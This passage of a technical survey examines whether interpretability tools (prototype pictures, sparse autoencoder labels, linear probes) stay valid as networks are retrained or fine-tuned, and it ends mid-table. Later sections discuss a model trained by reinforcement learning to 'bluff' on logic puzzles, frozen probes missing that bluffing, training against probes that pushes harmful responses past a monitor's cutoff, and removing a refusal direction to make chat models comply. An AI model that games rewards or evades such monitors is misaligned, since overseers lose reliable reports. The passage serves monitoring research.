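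Developers can sometimes change the rule. For the car, they could add that red and green lights never appear together. If the training data included images of pedestrians at green lights, an encoder that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then break the rule. The rule for addition can't be extended this way because it is already complete.

Concept labels are the most direct constraint, but in the worst case they have to cover every combination of concepts, because an encoder that sees the whole input can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get others wrong. Prototypes can reduce the number of labels needed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes an encoder that compares each input with a prototype of each concept, which is the average of a few labelled examples. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal space, this can rule out as many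 shortcuts as full concept labelling.

These methods have worked best on digits and simple shapes. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues list four methods, including concept labels and prototypes, that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images. None prevented every shortcut.

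## Prototypes when the feature extractor changes

People interpret a prototype network's stored vectors through pictures, much as they interpret a bottleneck model's concepts through names. The picture for each vector is the piece of a training photograph that produced it. The feature extractor turns images into patch vectors, so it determines which pieces of photographs match each stored vector. If the extractor changes, a stored vector can stay the same while its picture no longer shows what the vector matches.

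### Three training stages and the push

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages. They first train the feature extractor and the prototypes together, with the final layer frozen. The loss is the classification error plus two weighted terms:

$$\text{Clst} = \text{average of } \min_{p\,\in\,\text{own class}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\,\text{average of } \min_{p\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p\|^2$$

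Here $z$ ranges over the patch vectors of one image, and the averages run over the training images. The cluster cost (Clst) pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the image's class. The separation cost (Sep) pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Neither term requires the patch to show part of a bird, so if most photographs of a species contain sea, a patch of sea can satisfy both terms as well as a patch of wing.

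Then comes the push, which moves each prototype onto a real training patch:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\,\in\,Z_j}\|z-p_j\|$$

where $Z_j$ holds the patch vectors from the training images of the prototype's class. To draw the picture, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the network and enlarge the 7×7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

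In the last stage, developers freeze the extractor and the prototypes and adjust the final layer. A penalty shrinks the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "not a sparrow, because it has a gull's feet". They can then repeat the whole cycle.

The push changes the network, and Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. With $m$ prototypes per class, and under some conditions on how far the prototypes move, the correct class's score falls by at most

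$$\Delta = m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and no other class's score rises by more than that. The constant $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, as in their experiments, $\Delta$ is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the theorem guarantees the same prediction only if the correct species leads by about 14 or more. It also assumes that the extractor stays fixed while the prototypes move. Retraining a network with frozen prototypes does the opposite, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

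### An old picture on a fixed vector

Immediately after a push, the source patch is at distance zero from its prototype, so the similarity $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$ is at its maximum, $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is 9.2 for $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Suppose the internal space has two coordinates, with a prototype at $(0.8, 0.2)$ whose picture shows a barred wing.

| Patch | Vector at the push | Similarity | Vector after retraining | Similarity |
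|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred wing | (0.8, 0.2) | 9.2 | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| Grey sky | (0.2, 0.7) | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.3) | 4.6 |

The prototype has not moved, but it now responds to sky, while the user still sees a wing. As with the stripes and spots, freezing the final layer would not have prevented this. The task loss might not have prevented it either, because ProtoPNet passes on only the highest similarity that each prototype reaches anywhere in the image. If most photos of this species show it against the sky, a high score from the sky supports the right answer just as well as a high score from the wing.

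An experiment in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek, 2019) shows how little meaning a fixed vector has on its own. Before training, the researchers placed one point per class on a sphere, spreading the points as widely as they could without looking at any images. They then kept the points fixed and trained an extractor to send each image towards the point for its class. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this reached 65.0% accuracy, against 62.1% with points on the coordinate axes. These points have no associated pictures and get all their meaning from the extractor.

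A developer who still has the source photograph can check a ProtoPNet prototype with little computation by running the photograph through the new extractor. If the similarity at the source patch has fallen below $\log(1/\epsilon)$, the vector and the picture no longer match exactly. A new push would give the prototype an accurate picture again, but in the example that picture would probably be of sky. The reading would then be accurate but not stable, and what users had learned about the prototype would no longer apply. A push also needs training images of the class, which the developer may not have kept.

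A prototype's picture can mislead even when it is made with the current extractor. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this on ProtoPNets that had not been retrained. With pixel changes too small for people to see, they made a prototype of a bird's head respond more strongly to the bird's stomach, while the network still classified the species correctly. On one network, such an attack worked for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 93% of 200 test photographs. They also trained networks on photographs in which half the species had heavy JPEG compression. One of these networks correctly classified 82% of test photographs with the same compression, but only 46% of the originals. Its prototypes depended on compression traces, which their pictures did not reveal. Randomly compressing training images of every species largely removed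 the problem.

Later work found other mismatches. Nauta (2023) points out in *PIP-Net* that ProtoPNet's training encourages images of one class to share prototypes, so a single prototype could come to represent both a sun and a dog if either one determines the class. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that prototypes in existing designs respond to the entire image, not just to the part that the heat map highlights.

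### ICICLE and drift across tasks

In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) measured what happens to prototypes when a network learns new classes in groups. They split 200 bird species into 4, 10 or 20 tasks and trained on one task at a time, keeping no photographs from earlier tasks. All tasks share one extractor, and each adds its own prototypes and final layer. The old prototypes therefore depend on an extractor that keeps changing.

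Let $s^{\text{old}}_{ij}$ be the similarity between a prototype and the patch in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image, according to the model stored before a new task. Let $s^{\text{new}}_{ij}$ be the same quantity after training on that task. Rymarczyk and colleagues define interpretability concept drift as the average change:

$$\mathrm{ICD} = \text{average over } i,j \text{ of } \big|s^{\text{old}}_{ij} - s^{\text{new}}_{ij}\big|$$

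This measures stability. It includes changes in both the extractor and the prototype, and involves no judgement of whether the picture fits.

To limit the drift, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\big|s^{\text{old}}_{ij} - s^{\text{new}}_{ij}\big|$$

The mask $S_{ij}$ is 1 for the patches most similar to the old prototype and 0 elsewhere. It worked best when it covered only the most similar of the 49 patches. Like concept rehearsal, the penalty acts on the readings, but it uses the new task's photographs because the old ones are no longer available. It therefore protects an old prototype's response to old species only to the extent that the new birds resemble them. The penalty also ignores changes outside the mask. If the similarity at the old best patch stays at 3 while the similarity at a patch of sky rises from 1 to 5, the penalty is zero, even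 though the prototype now responds most strongly to the sky.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the patch vectors, or in their distances to the prototypes. Average accuracy on four tasks was 50.7% with the penalty on vectors, 53.5% on distances and 55.9% on similarities. The similarity penalty leaves more room to learn because it barely restricts patches that are far from every old prototype. In their version of the similarity formula, which uses $d$ in place of $d^2$, a patch that moves from distance 0.1 to 0.2 loses about 0.6 in similarity, while one that moves from 1.0 to 1.1 loses less than 0.05.

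ICICLE also starts each new task's prototypes close to old ones, on the assumption that a new species' wing will resemble one the network has already learned. This raised accuracy from 55.9% to 65.4%. Prototypes that started far from the old ones tended to settle on the background. Similarities to old prototypes fall as the extractor changes, so after the last task ICICLE adds a constant to the scores of each earlier task.

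To measure drift, the researchers compared the region each prototype highlighted after its own task with the region it highlighted after later tasks. They report the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A value of 1 means the regions are identical. One comparison method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The other two, learning without forgetting (LwF) and learning without memorizing (LwM), train the new model to match the old one's predictions or features.

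| Method (four tasks) | Overlap of regions | Accuracy, task given | Accuracy, task not given | First task at the end | Last task at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor | no change | 56.0% | 30.9% | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.151 | 22.9% | 17.7% | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| LwF | 0.188 | 30.1% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.3% |
| LwM | 0.325 | 45.2% | 18.0% | 19.5% | 77.2% |
| EWC | 0.334 | 44.5% | 21.3% | 24.4% | 60.2% |
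| ICICLE | 0.728 | 65.4% | 35.0% | 52.3% | 72.3% |
| All tasks trained together | – | 85.8% | 49.9% | – | – |

"Task given" means that the network is given the group of species a photograph comes from and chooses only among the species in that group. The last two columns also use this easier test.

Plain fine-tuning destroyed both the pictures and the network's performance on earlier tasks. Freezing the extractor kept the pictures perfectly, as Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge, but later species had to be classified using features learned before they arrived. ICICLE allows some drift so that the network can learn later species better. Its advantage over freezing narrows with more tasks. With 20 tasks, ICICLE averaged 49.7% and freezing 45.2%, and the uncertainty on each average was larger than the gap. The advantage held up better on 196 car models, where ICICLE scored 58.3% against 48.6%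 after 14 tasks.

The overlap score captures only part of drift, because it measures where a prototype responds but not how strongly. Other results show that the strength did change. In one run where the network had to choose among all the species, it identified only 2.8% of the first task's birds correctly before the researchers added their constants, and 23.3% afterwards. The constants raise the scores of all species in a task equally, so they cannot correct comparisons within that task. In a single run where the network was given the task, first-task accuracy fell from 80.6% to 51.4% as it learned three more tasks, although the average overlap for the first task's prototypes was 0.705. Over ten tasks, first-task accuracy fell from 92.0% to 24.4%. A prototype can therefore keep highlighting roughly the same part of the bird while becoming much less useful for telling species apart.

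Some of this difficulty comes from choosing to keep no old photographs. When the task was not given, GDumb, a simple method that trains on a small store of examples, scored 48.8% with ten photographs per species, compared with 35.0% for ICICLE. Stored photographs would also let a developer redo the push, or at least check the old pictures.

### Deleted prototypes that come back

People sometimes want a prototype to change because its picture shows that the network has learned to recognise the background. PIP-Net, a later prototype network, makes it easy to switch off unwanted prototypes, and *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) describes people correcting the model this way. But if the developer then retrains on the same data, the background still predicts the class, so the task loss still rewards any prototype that detects it. Language models can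 relearn pruned concepts in a similar way.

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues describe ProtoPDebug, which tries to stop a network from learning the same pattern again. A user looks at the training images that most activate each prototype and marks the highlighted patches as confounded or good. Confounded patches go into a forbidden set $F_y$ for class $y$, or for every class if the pattern is never relevant. Good ones go into a set $V_y$ of patches to keep. The developer then fine-tunes the network with two extra losses, averaged over the classes:

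$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over } y \text{ of } \max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y}\text{sim}(p,f), \qquad \ell_{\text{remember}} = -\,\text{average over } y \text{ of } \min_{p\in P_y,\,v\in V_y}\text{sim}(p,v)$$

where $P_y$ holds the prototypes for class $y$. The forgetting loss lowers the strongest match between any of these prototypes and any forbidden patch. The remembering loss raises the weakest match with a patch worth keeping. Taken literally, the remembering loss pulls every prototype of a class towards every kept patch, so it could merge a head prototype with a wing prototype. In the first version of the paper, Bontempelli and colleagues switched it off for the bird experiments and gave it a weight of 0.01 in the last round on X-rays, where the forgetting loss had a weight of 200.

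A controlled test of ProtoPDebug used five bird species, with a coloured square added to the training images of three but not to the test images. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and classified the test images poorly. With one forbidden example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean images. IAIA-BL, an earlier method that needs a person to outline the relevant pixels, did worse even with outlines for every training image. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes learned the water in the photographs, which was not on the forbidden list.

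For a more natural test, Bontempelli and colleagues chose bird species that ProtoPNet tends to recognise by their backgrounds, and asked ten people in each round whether the highlighted patches showed the bird. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After two rounds of correction, they accepted every prototype. On the five corrected species, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Most of the forbidden backgrounds did not return, but new ones appeared, such as the sea for one species. On chest X-rays, where hospital markings and other artefacts can reveal which patients have COVID-19, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other collections.

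Bontempelli and colleagues write that a prototype network without a forgetting loss is prone to relapse. These results fit that claim but don't test it separately, because the baseline in the tests on natural backgrounds and X-rays is an uncorrected ProtoPNet rather than one retrained after its bad prototypes were deleted. The training set-up also limits what we can conclude about a changing extractor. In the first version of the paper, the researchers froze the embedding layers, which make up most of the extractor, so that fine-tuning would mainly move the prototypes. They also turned off the push because they noticed that it drew prototypes towards the confounded patches. If the whole extractor were training, the vector of a forbidden patch would change too, and the loss would have to recompute it from the pixels to keep penalising similarity to that patch.

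### Retraining the backbone or only the last layer

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) compared deletion with several kinds of retraining on two types of model. For PIP-Net, they fine-tuned the whole network, including its backbone, the main part of the extractor. The other model was a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which uses CLIP, an existing model trained on images and captions, to score an image against written concepts such as "hooked beak". They froze all of this second model except the final linear layer.

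The study used two datasets with a known bias. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In MetaShift, the animals are cats and dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Six computer science students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to each task. The students agreed closely on PIP-Net's pictures (98% on Waterbirds) but much less on the written concepts (51%).

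Their own method, CBDebug, first records how strongly each unwanted concept appears in each training image, using the model as it was before retraining. This avoids the problem of drift, because the labels come from the extractor that the students inspected. CBDebug then pairs the recorded scores with the class labels, makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that an image's pair came from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

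$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Suppose 45 of 100 photographs show waterbirds on water, 45 show landbirds on land, and 5 show each of the two unusual combinations. Shuffling gives about 25 of each combination. Each common photograph gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and each unusual one gets 25/5 = 5. After weighting, all four combinations count equally, and the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also pastes or blends unwanted concepts into images with low weights, without changing their class labels.

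Enouen and Galhotra judged the methods mainly by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across all combinations of class and background.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
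| ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Added images only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

On PIP-Net, ordinary retraining undid most of the small gain from deletion. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that information about the background had returned to the network's representations. The pattern appears on both datasets, but the differences are about two points, no larger than the typical variation between sessions. Deletion harmed the post-hoc model more, probably because that model used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so few remained after deletion.

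The forgetting loss did not help here, in contrast to Bontempelli and colleagues' results. This may be because all of PIP-Net was free to change, so it could represent the background in a form that did not match the forbidden patches. But the architecture and data also differ, and no experiment has tested which of these differences is responsible.

The post-hoc model's concept scores are frozen, so what they measure cannot change, but the spurious pattern still returned through other concepts. The original model's five strongest concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, the top five included "bamboo". After CBDebug, all five described the bird. When GPT-3.5 did the marking instead of the students, deletion alone cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, while CBDebug raised it to 58.3%.

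Retraining only the last layer keeps each image's concept scores the same but can change which concepts the answer depends on. Retraining the backbone can change both. The post-hoc model gained more on Waterbirds than PIP-Net did (26 points against 7.5), but this doesn't show that last-layer retraining works better, because the post-hoc model started far lower, uses a different backbone, and varied by about 16 points between sessions.

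Another option is to avoid retraining after each correction. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes retraining a ProtoPNet as slow and not guaranteed to fix the flaw. It proposes finding many equally accurate ProtoPNets at once, so a user can pick one without the unwanted prototype.

After retraining PIP-Net with CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra drew new pictures of its prototypes, which show bird features in place of the bamboo that two of the strongest prototypes had shown. Redrawing them is the right way to inspect a retrained backbone, because the old pictures were made with the old extractor. Worst-group accuracy does not measure whether the prototypes that the students had approved still respond to the same parts of the bird. Applying ICICLE's overlap score to those prototypes before and after retraining would test this directly.

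## Frozen sparse features and probes on a fine-tuned language model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes normally lie outside a language model's computation path, so developers can keep them unchanged while the model changes. This is useful because SAEs are expensive to train, their latents need labels, and probes need labelled examples. But the labels carry the same risk as the pictures of prototypes. After fine-tuning, the texts used to label a latent may activate other latents.

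### What SAE transfer measures

Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In 2024, researchers tested whether SAEs trained on base models also work on the corresponding chat models. They replaced one layer's activations in the chat model with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Their main score was

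$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the result for the model Mistral-7B. The base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, and an SAE trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01%.

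It is easy to do well on this score because the baseline is setting the layer to zero, which ruins the model. Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer set to zero, so a reconstruction that raised the loss to 1.80 still scored almost 99%. The base and chat SAEs differed more on other measures. The base SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat activations, against 69.2% for the chat SAE, and used 126 active latents per token instead of 101.

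Transfer failed on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that opens a text. These make up less than 1% of tokens and are excluded from the figures above. Including them cut the base SAE's explained variance to 32.2%. Training the SAE on another 5 million tokens, after the original 800 million, brought it back to 65.4%. Transfer also failed for one entire model, Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ far more than those of the other models.

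A frozen SAE can still reconstruct activations well after its labels have become wrong. Suppose an SAE had one latent for each coordinate in the striped and spotted network, labelled "striped" and "spotted". If the coordinates swapped, the SAE would still reconstruct every activation perfectly, but both labels would be wrong.

### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared the latents themselves before and after fine-tuning. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. It has 26 layers, each with 1,152 activations per token. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights in four copies of the model, each on a different task. The tasks were MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics), WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests)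 and tool calling (writing structured commands for software). The first three had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while tool calling had only 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

Chopra used frozen SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, at layers 7, 13 and 22. After every 400 training examples, Chopra ran the test examples through the model and compared each token's activations with those from before training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chopra then did the same for the latents. The table gives both similarities at the end of training, using the largest SAE, which has 262,144 latents.

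| Task | Layer 7: activations, latents | Layer 13: activations, latents | Layer 22: activations, latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

At layer 22, training on MultiNLI rotated the activations by about 16 degrees on average and the latents by about 56 degrees. Much of the change came in the first 400 examples, which lowered the latent similarity at that layer to 0.740 for MultiNLI and 0.793 for GSM8K.

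Both numbers can be right at once, because activation vectors often share a large component that hardly varies. Take the vectors $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$. Their dot product is 100 and each has squared length 101, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

Subtracting the shared first component leaves $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0. Gemma Scope 2's SAE encoder can do this subtraction, because it removes a fixed vector from the activations before computing the latents. If that vector is $(10,0,0)$ and each latent responds to one of the other two coordinates, the latents change from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. However, if a third latent represented the shared component, with a value of 10, the latents' cosine similarity would also be 0.99. The drop in latent similarity therefore depends partly on how the SAE handles components the activations share.

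Two other properties of SAEs can exaggerate a small change. These SAEs set every latent below a learned threshold to zero, so with a threshold of 1, a latent whose input falls from 1.05 to 0.95 drops from 1.05 to 0. Large dictionaries can also contain near-duplicates. If two latents have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.95, a small change in the activations can switch one off and the other on. The similarity between the latents before and after the change is then 0, although the reconstruction has hardly changed and both latents may deserve the same label. Chopra found the same overall pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, but even the smaller one has 14 latents for every activation. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would show how much of the drop is due to the SAE.

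Chopra also tried to identify the latents that changed. The method finds the main directions in which the activations moved, adds each direction to the original activations, and selects the latents that switch on or off most often. A language model then sorts these latents into categories by their published descriptions. After training on MultiNLI, four of the ten selected latents at layer 22 were about computer code, which is unrelated to the task, though this is a small sample.

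Chopra's claim that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones has a similar problem. It is based on the method finding 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These totals follow from the procedure, which takes the top ten latents for each direction that causes unusually many switches. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by latent similarity, safety training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, and it changed layer 7 slightly less than MultiNLI or GSM8K did.

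The results come from one small model, and as far as the tables show, each training setup was run only once. They show that high cosine similarity between activations is poor evidence that SAE readings are stable. Nobody compared the labels with the texts that activated the latents after fine-tuning, so the results can't establish whether the labels became false.

### Old features on new inputs

An old SAE can still reconstruct the new activations even when the latents change this much. The simple explanation for the 2024 result was that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that this explanation is incomplete. In their account, the old features stay relevant, but fine-tuning changes when and how strongly they activate.

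SAEs were trained on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and kept the 100 strongest for each token. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change in weights harmed reconstruction less than the change in text.

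Galichin and colleagues then ran identical text through the base and chat versions and selected the tokens whose activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 12.7% and 17.1% of tokens, depending on the layer's depth. For each one, they compared the set $A$ of active latents in the two models:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

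The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents each, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. On the same tokens, the SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. The old SAE therefore captured part of the change by using other latents.

A low overlap can exaggerate the change here too. The comparison keeps only the top 100 latents, so one that slips from 100th place to 101st drops out completely. The old dictionary can describe the new activations, but this does not show that each entry's label still fits.

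Refusal is a more specific test of the argument, because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly don't. Earlier research found that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal. Removing it makes a chat model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues searched the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B separately for latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The top 64 latents from each model had only 5 in common. They then built the closest match to the refusal direction from each set.

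| | Latents chosen on the base model | Latents chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | under 5% | about 50% |

The interventions, all on the chat model, show that an SAE trained before the model learned to refuse already contained directions that can control refusal. The two sets of latents are harder to compare. The researchers measured chat activations at the last token of the chat format, but base models have no chat format, so they measured base activations at a line break after the request. Some of the difference between the two sets may come from these different token positions.

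Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* that fine-tuning for mathematics changed some latents far more than others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a collection of 817 worked mathematics problems, and compared the model's latents at layer 25 before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, and the other 75% was spread over the rest of the dictionary.

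Zeroing the most-changed latents quickly reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics test, while zeroing random ones had little effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes a small set of latents tied to particular abilities. But most latents are inactive on any given text, so zeroing a random one usually does nothing. The latents that change most on mathematics problems are probably among the most active on those problems, and zeroing them might have hurt the original model just as much. A fairer comparison would zero latents that are equally active on mathematics but changed little.

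Zhang and colleagues also assume, citing earlier work on Gemma Scope, that a latent usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning. They did not test this themselves. Training methods that penalise SAE latents, such as BLOCK-EM, depend on the same assumption.

### A new trigger or a new meaning

A latent labelled "apologies" on a base model might, after fine-tuning, also become active on harmful requests. If this happens because the chat model is about to produce an apology, the latent has kept its meaning and gained a new trigger. But the latent may instead have changed meaning, and now represent that a request is harmful, whatever the model goes on to write. In both cases, the label would be wrong as a description of the input text, because the request contains no apology.

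Comparing how often the latent is active before and after can't separate the two cases. These tests can.

| Test | If only the trigger changed | If the meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old example apologies through the new model | The latent is still active | It may be inactive |
| Add the latent's direction to each model | Both produce more apologies | The new model refuses, possibly without apologising |
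| Remove the direction from the new model | It refuses without saying sorry | It complies with more harmful requests |
| Label the latent again, without seeing the old label | The new label concerns what the model is about to say | The new label concerns the kind of request |

The second test is the most informative because it compares what the same direction does in the two models. Galichin and colleagues made such interventions only in the chat model, where they showed that directions from the old dictionary control refusal. They did not show what those directions did before fine-tuning. The directions may have kept their meaning and gained a new trigger, as Galichin and colleagues describe it, or their meaning may have changed.

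Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests new triggers. They put solved mathematics problems into the original model's prompt instead of training on them, and recorded which latents changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also in the top 100 after fine-tuning. A prompt does not change the weights, so it can change which latents are active but not what the network does with them. If fine-tuning affects these latents in much the same way as the prompt, their meaning need not have changed. This evidence is indirect, since the same latent could change for different reasons in the two cases.

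*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models together, and reaches a compatible conclusion. It reports that fine-tuning on worked reasoning repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed others found only in the base model. Blocking the training signal to the shared features removed the reasoning ability, but blocking it to the base-only features did not. The term "repurposed" does not specify which of the two kinds of change took place.

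### Three ways for a probe to go wrong

Probes are easier to check than SAE latents because they come with labelled examples. A developer can run the same examples through the new model and compare the frozen probe with a refitted one. The developer can then tell whether the probe's cutoff is out of date, its direction is out of date, or the information has been lost.

Suppose a probe uses only the first of two coordinates and outputs "yes" when that coordinate is above 1. On the original model, every yes-case is at $(2,0)$ and every no-case is at $(0,0)$.

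| What fine-tuning did | Yes-cases | No-cases | Frozen probe's ranking | Frozen probe's answers | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | perfect | all correct | perfect |
| Shifted everything | (3.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | perfect | all "yes" | perfect |
| Changed the direction | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | chance | all "no" | perfect |
| Erased the difference | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | chance | all "no" | chance |

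AUC measures only how a probe ranks examples, so it does not change when every score rises by the same amount. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff. A frozen probe with high AUC but low accuracy therefore needs a new cutoff. When AUC is low, the probe either needs a new direction or has lost its signal, and the refitted probe shows which.

### Stale cutoffs

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a clear case of a stale cutoff. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if the model also correctly listed everything that could be derived. When the reward for the unproved answer was too high, the model came to say "derivable" on at least 80% of the underivable puzzles, which they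 call bluffing.

A linear probe fitted before the training and then kept fixed still separated derivable from underivable puzzles in ten models that ended up bluffing, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the models did. In runs that ended honest, the probe was still right 91% to 99.6% of the time at that cutoff.

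So the information was still present in nearly the same direction. But a developer using the old cutoff to catch bluffing would have missed most of it, and would not have noticed the problem from the honest runs. A few labelled puzzles are enough to set a new cutoff, which takes much less work than refitting the whole probe.

The probe may also have measured both the truth and the model's upcoming answer from the start, because the original model usually answered correctly. Suppose the score is $2t + 3a$, where $t$ is 1 if the goal is derivable and −1 if it isn't, and $a$ is the same for the model's answer. A model that answers correctly gives scores of 5 and −5. A model that always answers "derivable" gives 5 for derivable puzzles and $-2+3=1$ for underivable ones. The ranking is still perfect, but both scores are above a cutoff of 0. The pattern that Bottman and Oblomkov saw would then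 appear even if the network still represented the truth and its answer in the same way. Fitting the probe on puzzles that the original model got wrong, as well as those it got right, would help separate the truth from the model's answer.

A shift is easier to predict when developers train against the probe itself. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the training signal included a frozen probe's score and directly favored lowering it. During fine-tuning, the average score of harmful responses fell past the probe's boundary, though harmful and harmless responses stayed separable. Bottman and Oblomkov used their probe only to examine the finished models, which shows that a cutoff can become outdated even when the model isn't trained against the probe.

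A probe's cutoff can fail on new data even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. A cutoff that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench. A developer who sees a frozen probe's accuracy fall after fine-tuning should therefore first check whether the test data also changed.

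### Directions that move

The largest test of frozen probes found that their rankings often get worse too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes on the instruction-tuned models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and measured each probe again, making 2,520 comparisons across layers and repeated fits.

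Some updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rest were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. QLoRA does this on a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes ending below 0.70 |
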